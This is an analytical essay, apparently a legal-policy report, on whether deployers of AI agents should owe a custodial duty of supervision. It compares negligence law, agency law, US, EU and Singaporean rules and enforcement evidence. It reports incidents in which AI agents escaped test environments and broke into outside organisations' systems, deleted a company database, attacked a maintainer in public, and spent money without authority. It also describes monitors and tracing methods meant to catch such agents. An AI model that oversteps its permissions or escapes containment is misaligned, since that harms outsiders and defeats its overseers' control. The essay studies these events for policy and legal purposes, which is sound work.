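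Meta confirmed a similar incident in August (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular had run the tests in all these cases, so the incidents look more like one shared fault than several independent failures by careful organisations. Still, none of Irregular's customers noticed the fault in time.

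Part of the trouble was split responsibility. Sabin's source said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Similarly, each parent in a home may assume the other has locked the gun away. If a custodial duty applied to agents, lawmakers would have to say who owes it when a contractor runs the agent.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the companies weren't monitoring their models in real time. She asked what chance other organisations would have if the leading AI companies couldn't contain their own agents. That may be too pessimistic, because the companies were deliberately testing hacking skills with some of the usual protections removed, which few ordinary deployers will ever do. But an ordinary deployer has no team that could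 search millions of records afterwards.

To repair the gaps, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also built an automated monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to leave its test environment, and it now wants testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every test. The company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but that effort overlooked tests run by outside partners.

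### Why deployers go without safeguards

Deployers neglect safeguards out of ignorance, for convenience, to save money, or because someone else will bear the loss. No one seems to have measured how common each reason is, and several can contribute to a single accident. A legal duty would probably affect neglect differently depending on the reason, though this is an inference.

The main problem at Anthropic and Irregular was that they wrongly believed their safeguard was in place. *ASTELD* similarly traces some of the exposed OpenClaw agents to mistakes in configuring the software that runs them. The threat of a penalty does little to deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong, just as it does little to deter parents who wrongly believe their teenager can't open the safe. A duty could still help if it required a check, such as testing whether an isolated agent really is cut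 off before using it. The deployer would then find the mistake without having to suspect it.

Some deployers knowingly skip safeguards for convenience. eSecurity Planet reports that some OpenClaw owners expose their agents to make remote access easier. Engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, had grown so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely, so the company adopted Anthropic's automated check. A penalty might persuade such people to put up with the interruptions, but it could also lead them to approve more requests without reading them. As with gun locks, a duty would probably work better on this group if they could meet it with safeguards that rarely interrupt them.

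Cost matters most to firms that have weighed the risk and decided to accept it. That decision can be sensible when the firm would bear the whole loss, but not for everyone else when much of the harm would fall on outsiders, such as the maintainer whom an agent attacked in public. That agent's operator seems to have lost very little, so had little reason to read its posts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approval rule would cost a firm $20,000 a year in delays and prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the accident would cost the firm $500,000, the rule would save it an average of $5,000 a year, so the firm would be better off without it. If the accident would also cost customers $2 million and the firm had to compensate them in full, the rule would save the firm $25,000 a year and be worth adopting. If customers recovered only half of their losses, the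 rule would save the firm $15,000 a year, and the firm would again be better off without it.

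## What duties does the law already place on deployers?

In the United States, anyone harmed by a careless deployer of an AI agent can already sue for negligence. Few laws anywhere require a deployer to supervise an agent before it does harm, and most of those cover only particular uses, such as hiring or lending. A custodial duty would therefore add to existing law, but less than if deployers now had no legal duties. How much it would add depends partly on how often victims can win under existing law. In the earlier example of the approval rule, the firm's best choice depended on whether customers recovered all of their losses or only half.

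### Negligence

American negligence law applies to any activity, and requires a victim to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable harm. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025) lists ways a deployer could breach its duty: choosing a system unfit for the task, failing to train its staff, letting the system run without adequate human oversight, or relying on it for high-stakes decisions despite known accuracy problems. MacKenzie, a retired judge, thinks courts can handle all of these without new law.

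Courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. A defendant was negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. The approval rule cost $20,000 a year and would have prevented an accident with a 1% yearly chance. The loss to the firm and its customers was $2.5 million, so P × L is $25,000, which is more than B. A firm without the rule was negligent by this test, and its customers should be able to recover their losses. In theory, the threat of that lawsuit would persuade the firm to adopt the rule without any new duty.

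Nobody knows these probabilities, so a court would probably look at what other deployers do and what experts recommend. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies have issued guidance recommending narrow permissions, human oversight, logging and monitoring for AI agents. Deployers don't have to follow it, but a victim's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful deployer does. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, expects the standard to change quickly. Running an agent with little oversight may seem reasonable today but count as negligence once better practices are established.

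In most states, a person who loses only money, with no injury or damaged property, usually can't recover it by suing a stranger for negligence. This limit matters more for agents than for guns, because a gunshot wound is an injury, while many agent accidents cause lost data, lost bookings or lost working time. The rental businesses that used PocketOS could rely on their contracts with it, but people who had hoped to rent from those businesses had no contract with PocketOS. It is also unclear how far courts will treat deleted data as damaged property.

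### When does an agent's act bind its deployer?

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, and courts may extend some of it to software. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz sets out the main doctrines. The principal, the person being represented, is bound by acts they authorised expressly or by implication (actual authority). They are also bound if their own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority (apparent authority). A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may become responsible for it afterwards (ratification).

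Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship shows how American agency law, if it applied, might treat a deal made by an AI agent. He had asked his agent for a speaking slot or some meetings, which arguably didn't include permission to spend 24,000 Swiss francs. The organisers could still claim apparent authority if, for instance, he had let the agent write from his own email account. They could also claim ratification if he had then used the sponsor's privileges. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

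Early cases suggest that companies can't easily avoid responsibility for their AI systems. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told a customer about bereavement fares. In California, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. That theory extends responsibility to the developer without removing it from the deployer.

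Courts could go further and treat AI agents like employees. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however well it supervised them. Careful deployers would then be liable along with careless ones, and a duty of reasonable care would add little. But agency law normally requires the agent to consent to the relationship, which software presumably can't do, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz calls the question of responsibility unsettled.

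### California and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, commonly called AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to deployers as well as developers. The section is narrow, as Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. It creates no strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else.

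If PocketOS were sued in California, it couldn't blame Claude's autonomy for the deletion, but it could still argue that Railway should have required confirmation, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The second argument is close to the one AB 316 forbids, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

Colorado came closest to imposing a custodial duty. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. The AI company xAI challenged the Act in court, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the state repealed it and passed a narrower law. The new law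 drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that uses personal data to influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Deployers must tell people that they use such software and must keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days. On request, it must offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable.

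A human review counts only if the reviewer has training and the authority to overrule the decision, considers the original evidence, and doesn't simply default to the software's answer. On paper, such a rule would prohibit the reflexive clicking that Anthropic found among Claude Code users. But in Colorado the review comes only after a decision has harmed someone, so it works as an appeal and doesn't restrain the software beforehand.

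Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking it to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The 60-day period makes sense for a missing notice, which a company can still supply, but would make little sense for a deleted database. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

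Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that date in late November in *A view from DC*. California's privacy rules on automated decisions begin the same day. The attorney general must finish the regulations by then. In the meantime, he has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and that he hasn't defined the phrase. Businesses want a firm grace period instead. A different worry, for reducing accidents, is that an enforcer who pursues only intentional violations leaves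 ordinary carelessness alone, as reckless-provision laws do with guns.

Colorado's new law would not have covered the agent that wiped the television season, because the incident didn't involve a decision about a person. California's AB 316 would apply to any lawsuit in the state over a similar loss, but it doesn't require deployers to supervise their agents. No state appears to have a statute that specifically penalises negligent supervision of an AI agent, and Baker McKenzie finds that few American laws or court decisions mention AI agents at all.

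### Federal law on hacking

The federal government has so far concentrated on people who use agents to commit crimes. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. The order mentions AI agents by name. It gives prosecutors no new powers, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. It also sets no standard for how deployers must supervise their agents.

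The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional or knowing access. If the man in Australia whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness class had lived in the United States, prosecutors would have needed to show that he meant the agent to break in, not just that he failed to limit it.

Companies can also sue under the same Act, and one such case may restrict which websites agents can use. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the customers' permission did not replace Amazon's. The order is on hold while an appeals court considers the case. If it stands, website owners could bar agents from their customers' accounts, and a deployer would need to check that both the website and the customer permit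 access.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does require supervision before anything goes wrong, though its main duties on deployers don't apply yet. Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. They will have to follow the developer's instructions and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight. They will also have to monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. National regulators will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

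The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even once they apply, Article 26 won't cover many of the agents in the incidents so far. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so most hobbyists running OpenClaw at home would have no duties as deployers.

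The EU has also dropped a proposed law that would have helped victims sue. Under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved fault and harm, courts would also have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced the directive's withdrawal in 2025, so victims still depend on each country's own rules for claims against a careless deployer.

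Claims against producers are about to get easier in the EU. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it treats software as a product. A producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care. Courts can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. Part of the abandoned presumption survives, but only for claims against producers. A deployer generally counts as a producer only if it substantially modifies the product or sells it under its own name. The directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't compensate a company like PocketOS for losing its customer database.

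### The investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Act's first big enforcement test concerns agents, but the duties it tests fall on developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had entered the three organisations described earlier. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, which the Commission's AI Office judged insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

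The European Commission has not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January, and a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies may have a defence under the AI Act's research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real computers, though only by accident, so either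 side could cite that clause.

The Commission is pursuing Anthropic as the developer of a powerful model, although Anthropic also deployed the agents. A shipping company whose agent broke into a rival's systems in the same way would not owe a developer's duties. It would be subject to ordinary tort and computer-crime law and, if its system were high-risk, to the AI Act's duties on deployers.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

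Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 for organisations that build or deploy agents. The framework recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and access to tools from the outset, choosing the points at which a person must approve an action, testing the agent before use, monitoring it afterwards, and telling users what it can do. These recommendations are close to the safeguards a custodial duty would need, but they are voluntary. According to Lee and colleagues, the authority has also examined how private law might divide responsibility for harm caused by an agent, without settling on a single answer.

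The table sets these laws side by side.

| Law | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Everyone, including every deployer | Carelessness that causes foreseeable harm | Victims, by suing | In force |
| US agency law | Whoever the agent acts for | An act they authorised, seemed to authorise or accepted | The other party, by suing | In force, but its use for AI is unsettled |
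| California's AB 316 | No new duty; limits the defence of anyone who developed, modified or used AI | A lawsuit over harm from AI | Courts | In force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Deployers and developers of decision software | Use in decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US computer-crime law | Everyone | Intentional or knowing access without permission | Prosecutors and some victims | In force; AI cases a priority since June |
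| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Professional deployers of high-risk systems | Use of the system | National regulators | Starts 2 December 2027 for most uses |
| EU AI Act, rules on powerful models | Developers | Offering the model in the EU | European Commission | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Producers | A defective product harms an individual | Victims, by suing | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |
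| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Deploying an agent | Nobody | Published January 2026 |

The stricter gun storage laws apply to ordinary owners, take effect before an injury, and carry a penalty that the state can impose. None of the laws covered in this section does all three for AI deployers. Article 26 applies before an injury and carries a state penalty, but it covers only certain uses, while negligence law covers every deployer but applies only after harm.

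### Is negligence law enough?

Lawyers disagree more about whether victims can prove their case than about whether negligence law applies to deployers. MacKenzie is relatively confident that victims can. He argues that a deployer need only act as a reasonably prudent organisation would, a standard that requires no software engineering expertise. He adds that courts already handle complicated causes such as chemical exposure and drug side effects.

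Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also opposes sweeping reform, but thinks victims will struggle to prove their cases. An AI system can go wrong even when everyone was careful, so it may be unclear whether negligence caused the harm. Victims also know much less about the system than its developer or deployer does. If they can't prove their case, they bear the loss, and deployers have less reason to prevent it.

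Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called loss of chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent destroys data worth $2 million to customers, and that an approval step would have had a 40% chance of stopping it. Under the usual rule, the customers must show that the missing step more likely than not caused the loss. They can't, since 40% is less than half, so they recover nothing. Under loss of chance, the deployer pays in proportion to the probability:

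0.4 × $2 million = $800,000

The example may even overstate the customers' case. Few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command, so a deployer could plausibly argue that an approval step would have made no difference.

But the difficulty depends on the safeguard. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however strangely the model behaves. If an agent with that permission deletes one, the victim has to show only that the deployer could reasonably have withheld the permission. Most of Herbosch's concerns about opaque systems apply more strongly to developers, whose alleged mistakes lie in training. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly says in the Axios report that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

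Proving a breach may be harder than proving causation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show negligence, which is harder while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His comments were about developers, but the uncertainty over norms affects deployers too.

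A custodial statute that named the expected safeguards would remove much of that uncertainty. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Victims could then point to a missing backup or an unrestricted password without persuading a jury that a careful company would have acted differently. The statute could also require logs, which would help victims prove causation. At present, a deployer that keeps no records may be harder to sue than one that keeps good ones.

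Existing law gives deployers some reason to adopt safeguards. Lee and colleagues advise defendants to show how they limited an agent's authority and what controls they had in place, because that evidence distinguishes a reasonably supervised agent from an unmanaged one. A company with good lawyers will have heard this advice, but a hobbyist probably won't have, and might not hear about a new statute either.

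Herbosch warns that imposing liability too readily could slow useful technology, because AI can bring benefits to society that neither developers nor users capture, such as fewer accidents as autonomous vehicles improve. He would hold users to account mainly when they understood the risks and could make an informed choice. Requiring a short list of cheap safeguards would probably discourage little worthwhile use, but a duty to prevent every foreseeable accident might discourage a lot.

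Lawsuits also can't reach a careless deployer whose agent has not yet caused harm. An agent with the power to delete a company's records may run for years without deleting any, and until it does, nobody has a claim. Better rules on proof would not change that. A custodial duty that applied as soon as the agent started work would cover such a deployer, though a regulator would still have to learn that the agent existed.

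## Would careless deployers be caught and made to pay?

A custodial duty for AI agents would probably be easier to enforce against large companies than gun storage laws are against households. Small firms and hobbyists would be harder to find, and many couldn't pay for serious damage. The closest test so far is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It puts a duty on employers that use software to screen job applicants, not on the companies that make the software, and the city can fine an employer before any applicant proves harm. The city hardly enforced the law in its first two years.

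### New York's hiring law

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must pay an independent auditor each year to test its hiring software for racial and gender bias. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation could cost up to $547,500 a year.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

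The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law, since some probably used no such software and others may have sent their notices by email. But employers also had a good deal of freedom to decide whether the law covered them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence such as a recruiter's opinion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would be covered, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

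The researchers call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or was never covered by it, and has no formal way under the law to challenge the employer's decision.

Employers with poor results also had a reason to hide them, because a published audit can help a rejected applicant sue, while withholding it risks only a fine. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

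That fine was unlikely. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When they phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

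The sample of 32 companies included only employers that had published an audit, and so had made some effort to comply. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it received very few complaints and seldom looked for violations itself. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so complaints were a poor way to find offenders. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, it had that power and rarely used it.

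Enforcement may now be tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Connecticut's law, which starts in October 2027, borrows parts of New York's. It requires notices instead of audits and covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That wording, like New York's, may let employers decide whether they are covered.

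The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had complied by no longer using these tools for New York jobs, though nobody knows whether its recruiters are less biased than the tools.

The same loophole could undermine a custodial duty for agents. If a law covered only agents that act without human oversight, a company could avoid it by saying that an employee approves each step, even if that employee approves nearly everything, as most Claude Code users do. The researchers recommend defining the covered tools by their purpose, regardless of how the employer says it uses them. For agents, lawmakers could define coverage by what the agent can do, such as deleting customer records or spending money. A deployer would find it harder to dispute its agent's permissions than to dispute how closely its staff paid attention.

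### Noticing the harm and tracing it

Before a careless deployer pays for harm, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the deployer, prove what went wrong and collect the money.

How easily victims notice a harm depends on what kind it is. PocketOS knew at once that its database was gone, and the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post could read the post. Break-ins are easier to miss. Neither of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions by Anthropic's models. The person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class might have assumed it was a booking error.

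Deployers of AI agents are harder to trace than gun owners. When a child fires a pistol at home, the police find the gun, the child and usually the owner at one address. An agent may leave only an account name or a network address, with nothing that links it to a person. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the problem of agent attribution and proposes a way to trace agents. The affected website plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent's model can then search its records for the canary and find the account behind the agent. This method doesn't require anyone to register agents in advance, but it needs the host's cooperation. It would presumably not work for an agent running an openly available model on its owner's computer, because no outside company would hold the records.

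Many proposals instead give each agent a persistent identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish between copies of the same agent, so that investigators can tell which copy took each action. Like a number plate, an identifier is useful only if somebody keeps a register of owners. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a person or company. The registry would help most with deployers who were willing to register, and careless deployers would be the least likely to do so.

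An ordinary log of an agent's actions can omit who started the task. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent passes a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to obtain sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task. If different companies had deployed the two agents, each could blame the other. To prevent this, a log has to record every handover between agents, including who gave the original instruction.

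### Proving which safeguard was missing

Victims seldom win without access to the evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants won 101 of the 109 cases (93%) in which they obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, but only one of the 11 in which they obtained none.

The gap surely exaggerates the value of evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers take on strong cases, and strong claims are more likely to survive until a court orders disclosure. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and 11 cases are very few. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having evidence if they could make a specific, testable accusation, which comes close to counting good cases as cases with evidence. Still, the result fits common sense, since it is hard to prove that a company's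 agent had excessive permissions without seeing the permissions.

Logs would help here, but the deployer keeps them and may have reason not to. A deployer could avoid creating evidence by switching off its logs, just as an employer in New York could by not paying for an audit. A duty to keep logs would therefore need its own penalty. Lawmakers could also let courts presume that a safeguard was missing if the deployer can't produce the logs. That would give careful companies a reason to keep good logs as their best defence, but it would be harsh on a hobbyist who had never heard of the duty.

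### When the deployer can't pay

A victim who proves their case may still collect nothing if the person who harmed them is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court might order. In *The judgment proof problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects people's behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who causes $2 million of harm loses at most $30,000, so they have little reason to spend money on preventing the other $1.97 million.

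Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm to outsiders, and that a safeguard costing $5,000 a year would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents an average of $20,000 of harm a year. But the deployer compares the $5,000 with what it expects to pay victims. The last column of the table assumes that victims notice the harm 80% of the time, trace it in half of those cases and prove their claim in 60% of the cases they trace, so only 24% of accidents lead to payment.

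| Deployer's assets | Expected payment a year if victims always win | Expected payment a year if 24% of accidents lead to payment |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $300 | $72 |
| $300,000 | $3,000 | $720 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $2,400 |
| $2 million or more | $20,000 | $4,800 |

If victims always won, only deployers with more than $500,000 would buy the safeguard. If they won 24% of the time, not even the richest company in the table would buy it just to avoid lawsuits. Real deployers also lose their own data and customers in an accident, so they have other reasons to be careful.

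*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes people who escape paying because victims don't sue from people who can't pay, and the two problems need different remedies. If one accident in four leads to payment, courts could in principle restore a rich company's incentive to take care by making it pay four times the harm. Quadrupling the damages makes no difference to someone who has $30,000 and already can't cover the harm. Such a person also gains little from a safeguard that only makes accidents smaller. A backup that cut the loss from $2 million to $200,000 would greatly help customers, but a deployer with $30,000 would still lose everything.

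The choice between negligence and strict liability also matters a little. Suppose the safeguard cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2% instead of removing it. Under strict liability, the deployer would still pay for the remaining accidents, so it would need more than $625,000 for the safeguard to be worth buying. Under negligence, a deployer that bought the safeguard would owe nothing, so $500,000 would be enough.

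A fine for the missing safeguard itself avoids much of the problem, because the fine can be smaller than the harm. Most small firms could pay $20,000. If the chance of a fine were 25% a year, the expected cost would be $5,000 a year, equal to the price of the safeguard. Gun owners in Michigan face a much lower chance of a penalty, and employers in New York seem to have as well, so reaching 25% would require active checks.

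### Would insurance fill the gap?

Liability insurance would give victims someone who can pay, but people with too little money to pay victims themselves have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 considers buying $100,000 of cover. Seven-tenths of the premium would go toward the $70,000 they would never have paid anyway, so it may be sensible for them to go without insurance.

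Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because they can charge careless customers more. When they can't, insurance makes people less careful, since the insurer pays for accidents. Compulsory cover would also keep some people with few assets from using agents at all. That could be reasonable for an agent with access to other people's money, but excessive for one that sorts its owner's photographs.

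Insurers have begun to pull back from covering AI risks in ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurance data company Verisk wrote the clauses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions. Berkley's version, for policies covering directors and professionals, would exclude claims over almost any use of AI. Standard general liability policies already don't count electronic data as tangible property, so most would not have paid for a deleted database anyway. A deployer would usually need a cyber policy or one that covers professional mistakes for that.

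Insurance exclusions leave a large company to bear the full cost of its accidents, which should make it more careful. A small company can go bankrupt instead, leaving its customers without compensation. Blycha and colleagues warn that imposing strict liability before companies can insure against it would discourage them from using agents.

Insurers that do cover agents can demand safeguards as a condition. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures agents, has published a standard, AIUC-1, for the companies that build and run them. The standard requires full logs of an agent's actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Permissions and logs are digital records, so an insurer could probably check them more cheaply than it could check a gun cabinet. This is an inference, and any benefit depends on insurers actually checking.

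Cyber insurers have not always checked whether their customers use the safeguards they claim to use. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Travelers discovered after the attack that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. The insurer's condition had not led the company to protect its other systems, and its main effect was that Travelers didn't have to pay.

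### Bars and drunk customers

Many US states hold bars liable when they serve a visibly drunk person who then injures someone else. This duty is much like the one proposed for deployers, because the bartender doesn't drive the car but can stop serving the person who will. The comparison is an inference, and it has limits because a drunk driver, unlike an agent, can also be sued and jailed.

These laws seem to save lives. Rammohan and colleagues reviewed 11 studies in 2011 and found a median of 6.4% fewer alcohol-related road deaths where bars were liable, with estimates ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%. Much of this research has the same weakness as the gun studies, because states that hold bars liable may also take drunk driving more seriously in other ways.

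Wagenaar and Holder (1991) instead studied a single state, Texas, where two major lawsuits against servers, filed in 1983 and 1984, exposed bars to a new legal risk. Using traffic injury data from 1978 to 1988, they found that single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, fell by 6.5% after the first case and by a further 5.3% after the second. Texas also toughened its drunk-driving laws in 1984, so the lawsuits probably don't explain the whole fall. If they did cause much of it, bars must have responded to news of a lawsuit without waiting for a judgment.

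Active checking can change behaviour quickly. McKnight and Streff (1994) studied a campaign in Washtenaw County, Michigan, where plain-clothes police visited bars to catch staff serving drunk customers. Researchers sent in people pretending to be drunk. Staff refused to serve 17.5% of them before the campaign, 54.3% three months in, and 41.0% after a year. Refusals also rose in a comparison county, from 11.5% to 32.7%, so some of the gain had another cause. But the share of arrested drunk drivers who had been drinking in bars fell from 31.7% to 23.3% in Washtenaw County and didn't change significantly in the comparison county.

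Bars are unusually easy to supervise because they have a fixed address and a licence they can lose, officers can walk in, and anyone can pose as a customer. An inspector could test a company's public-facing agent by asking it to do something it should refuse, but couldn't do this with an agent that works only inside the company.

### Data breach notification

The public learned of Anthropic's break-ins because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. A company that expected a fine might search less thoroughly. US states faced a similar problem with stolen personal data and responded by requiring companies to tell the people affected. California's law took effect first, in 2003, and other states followed at different times.

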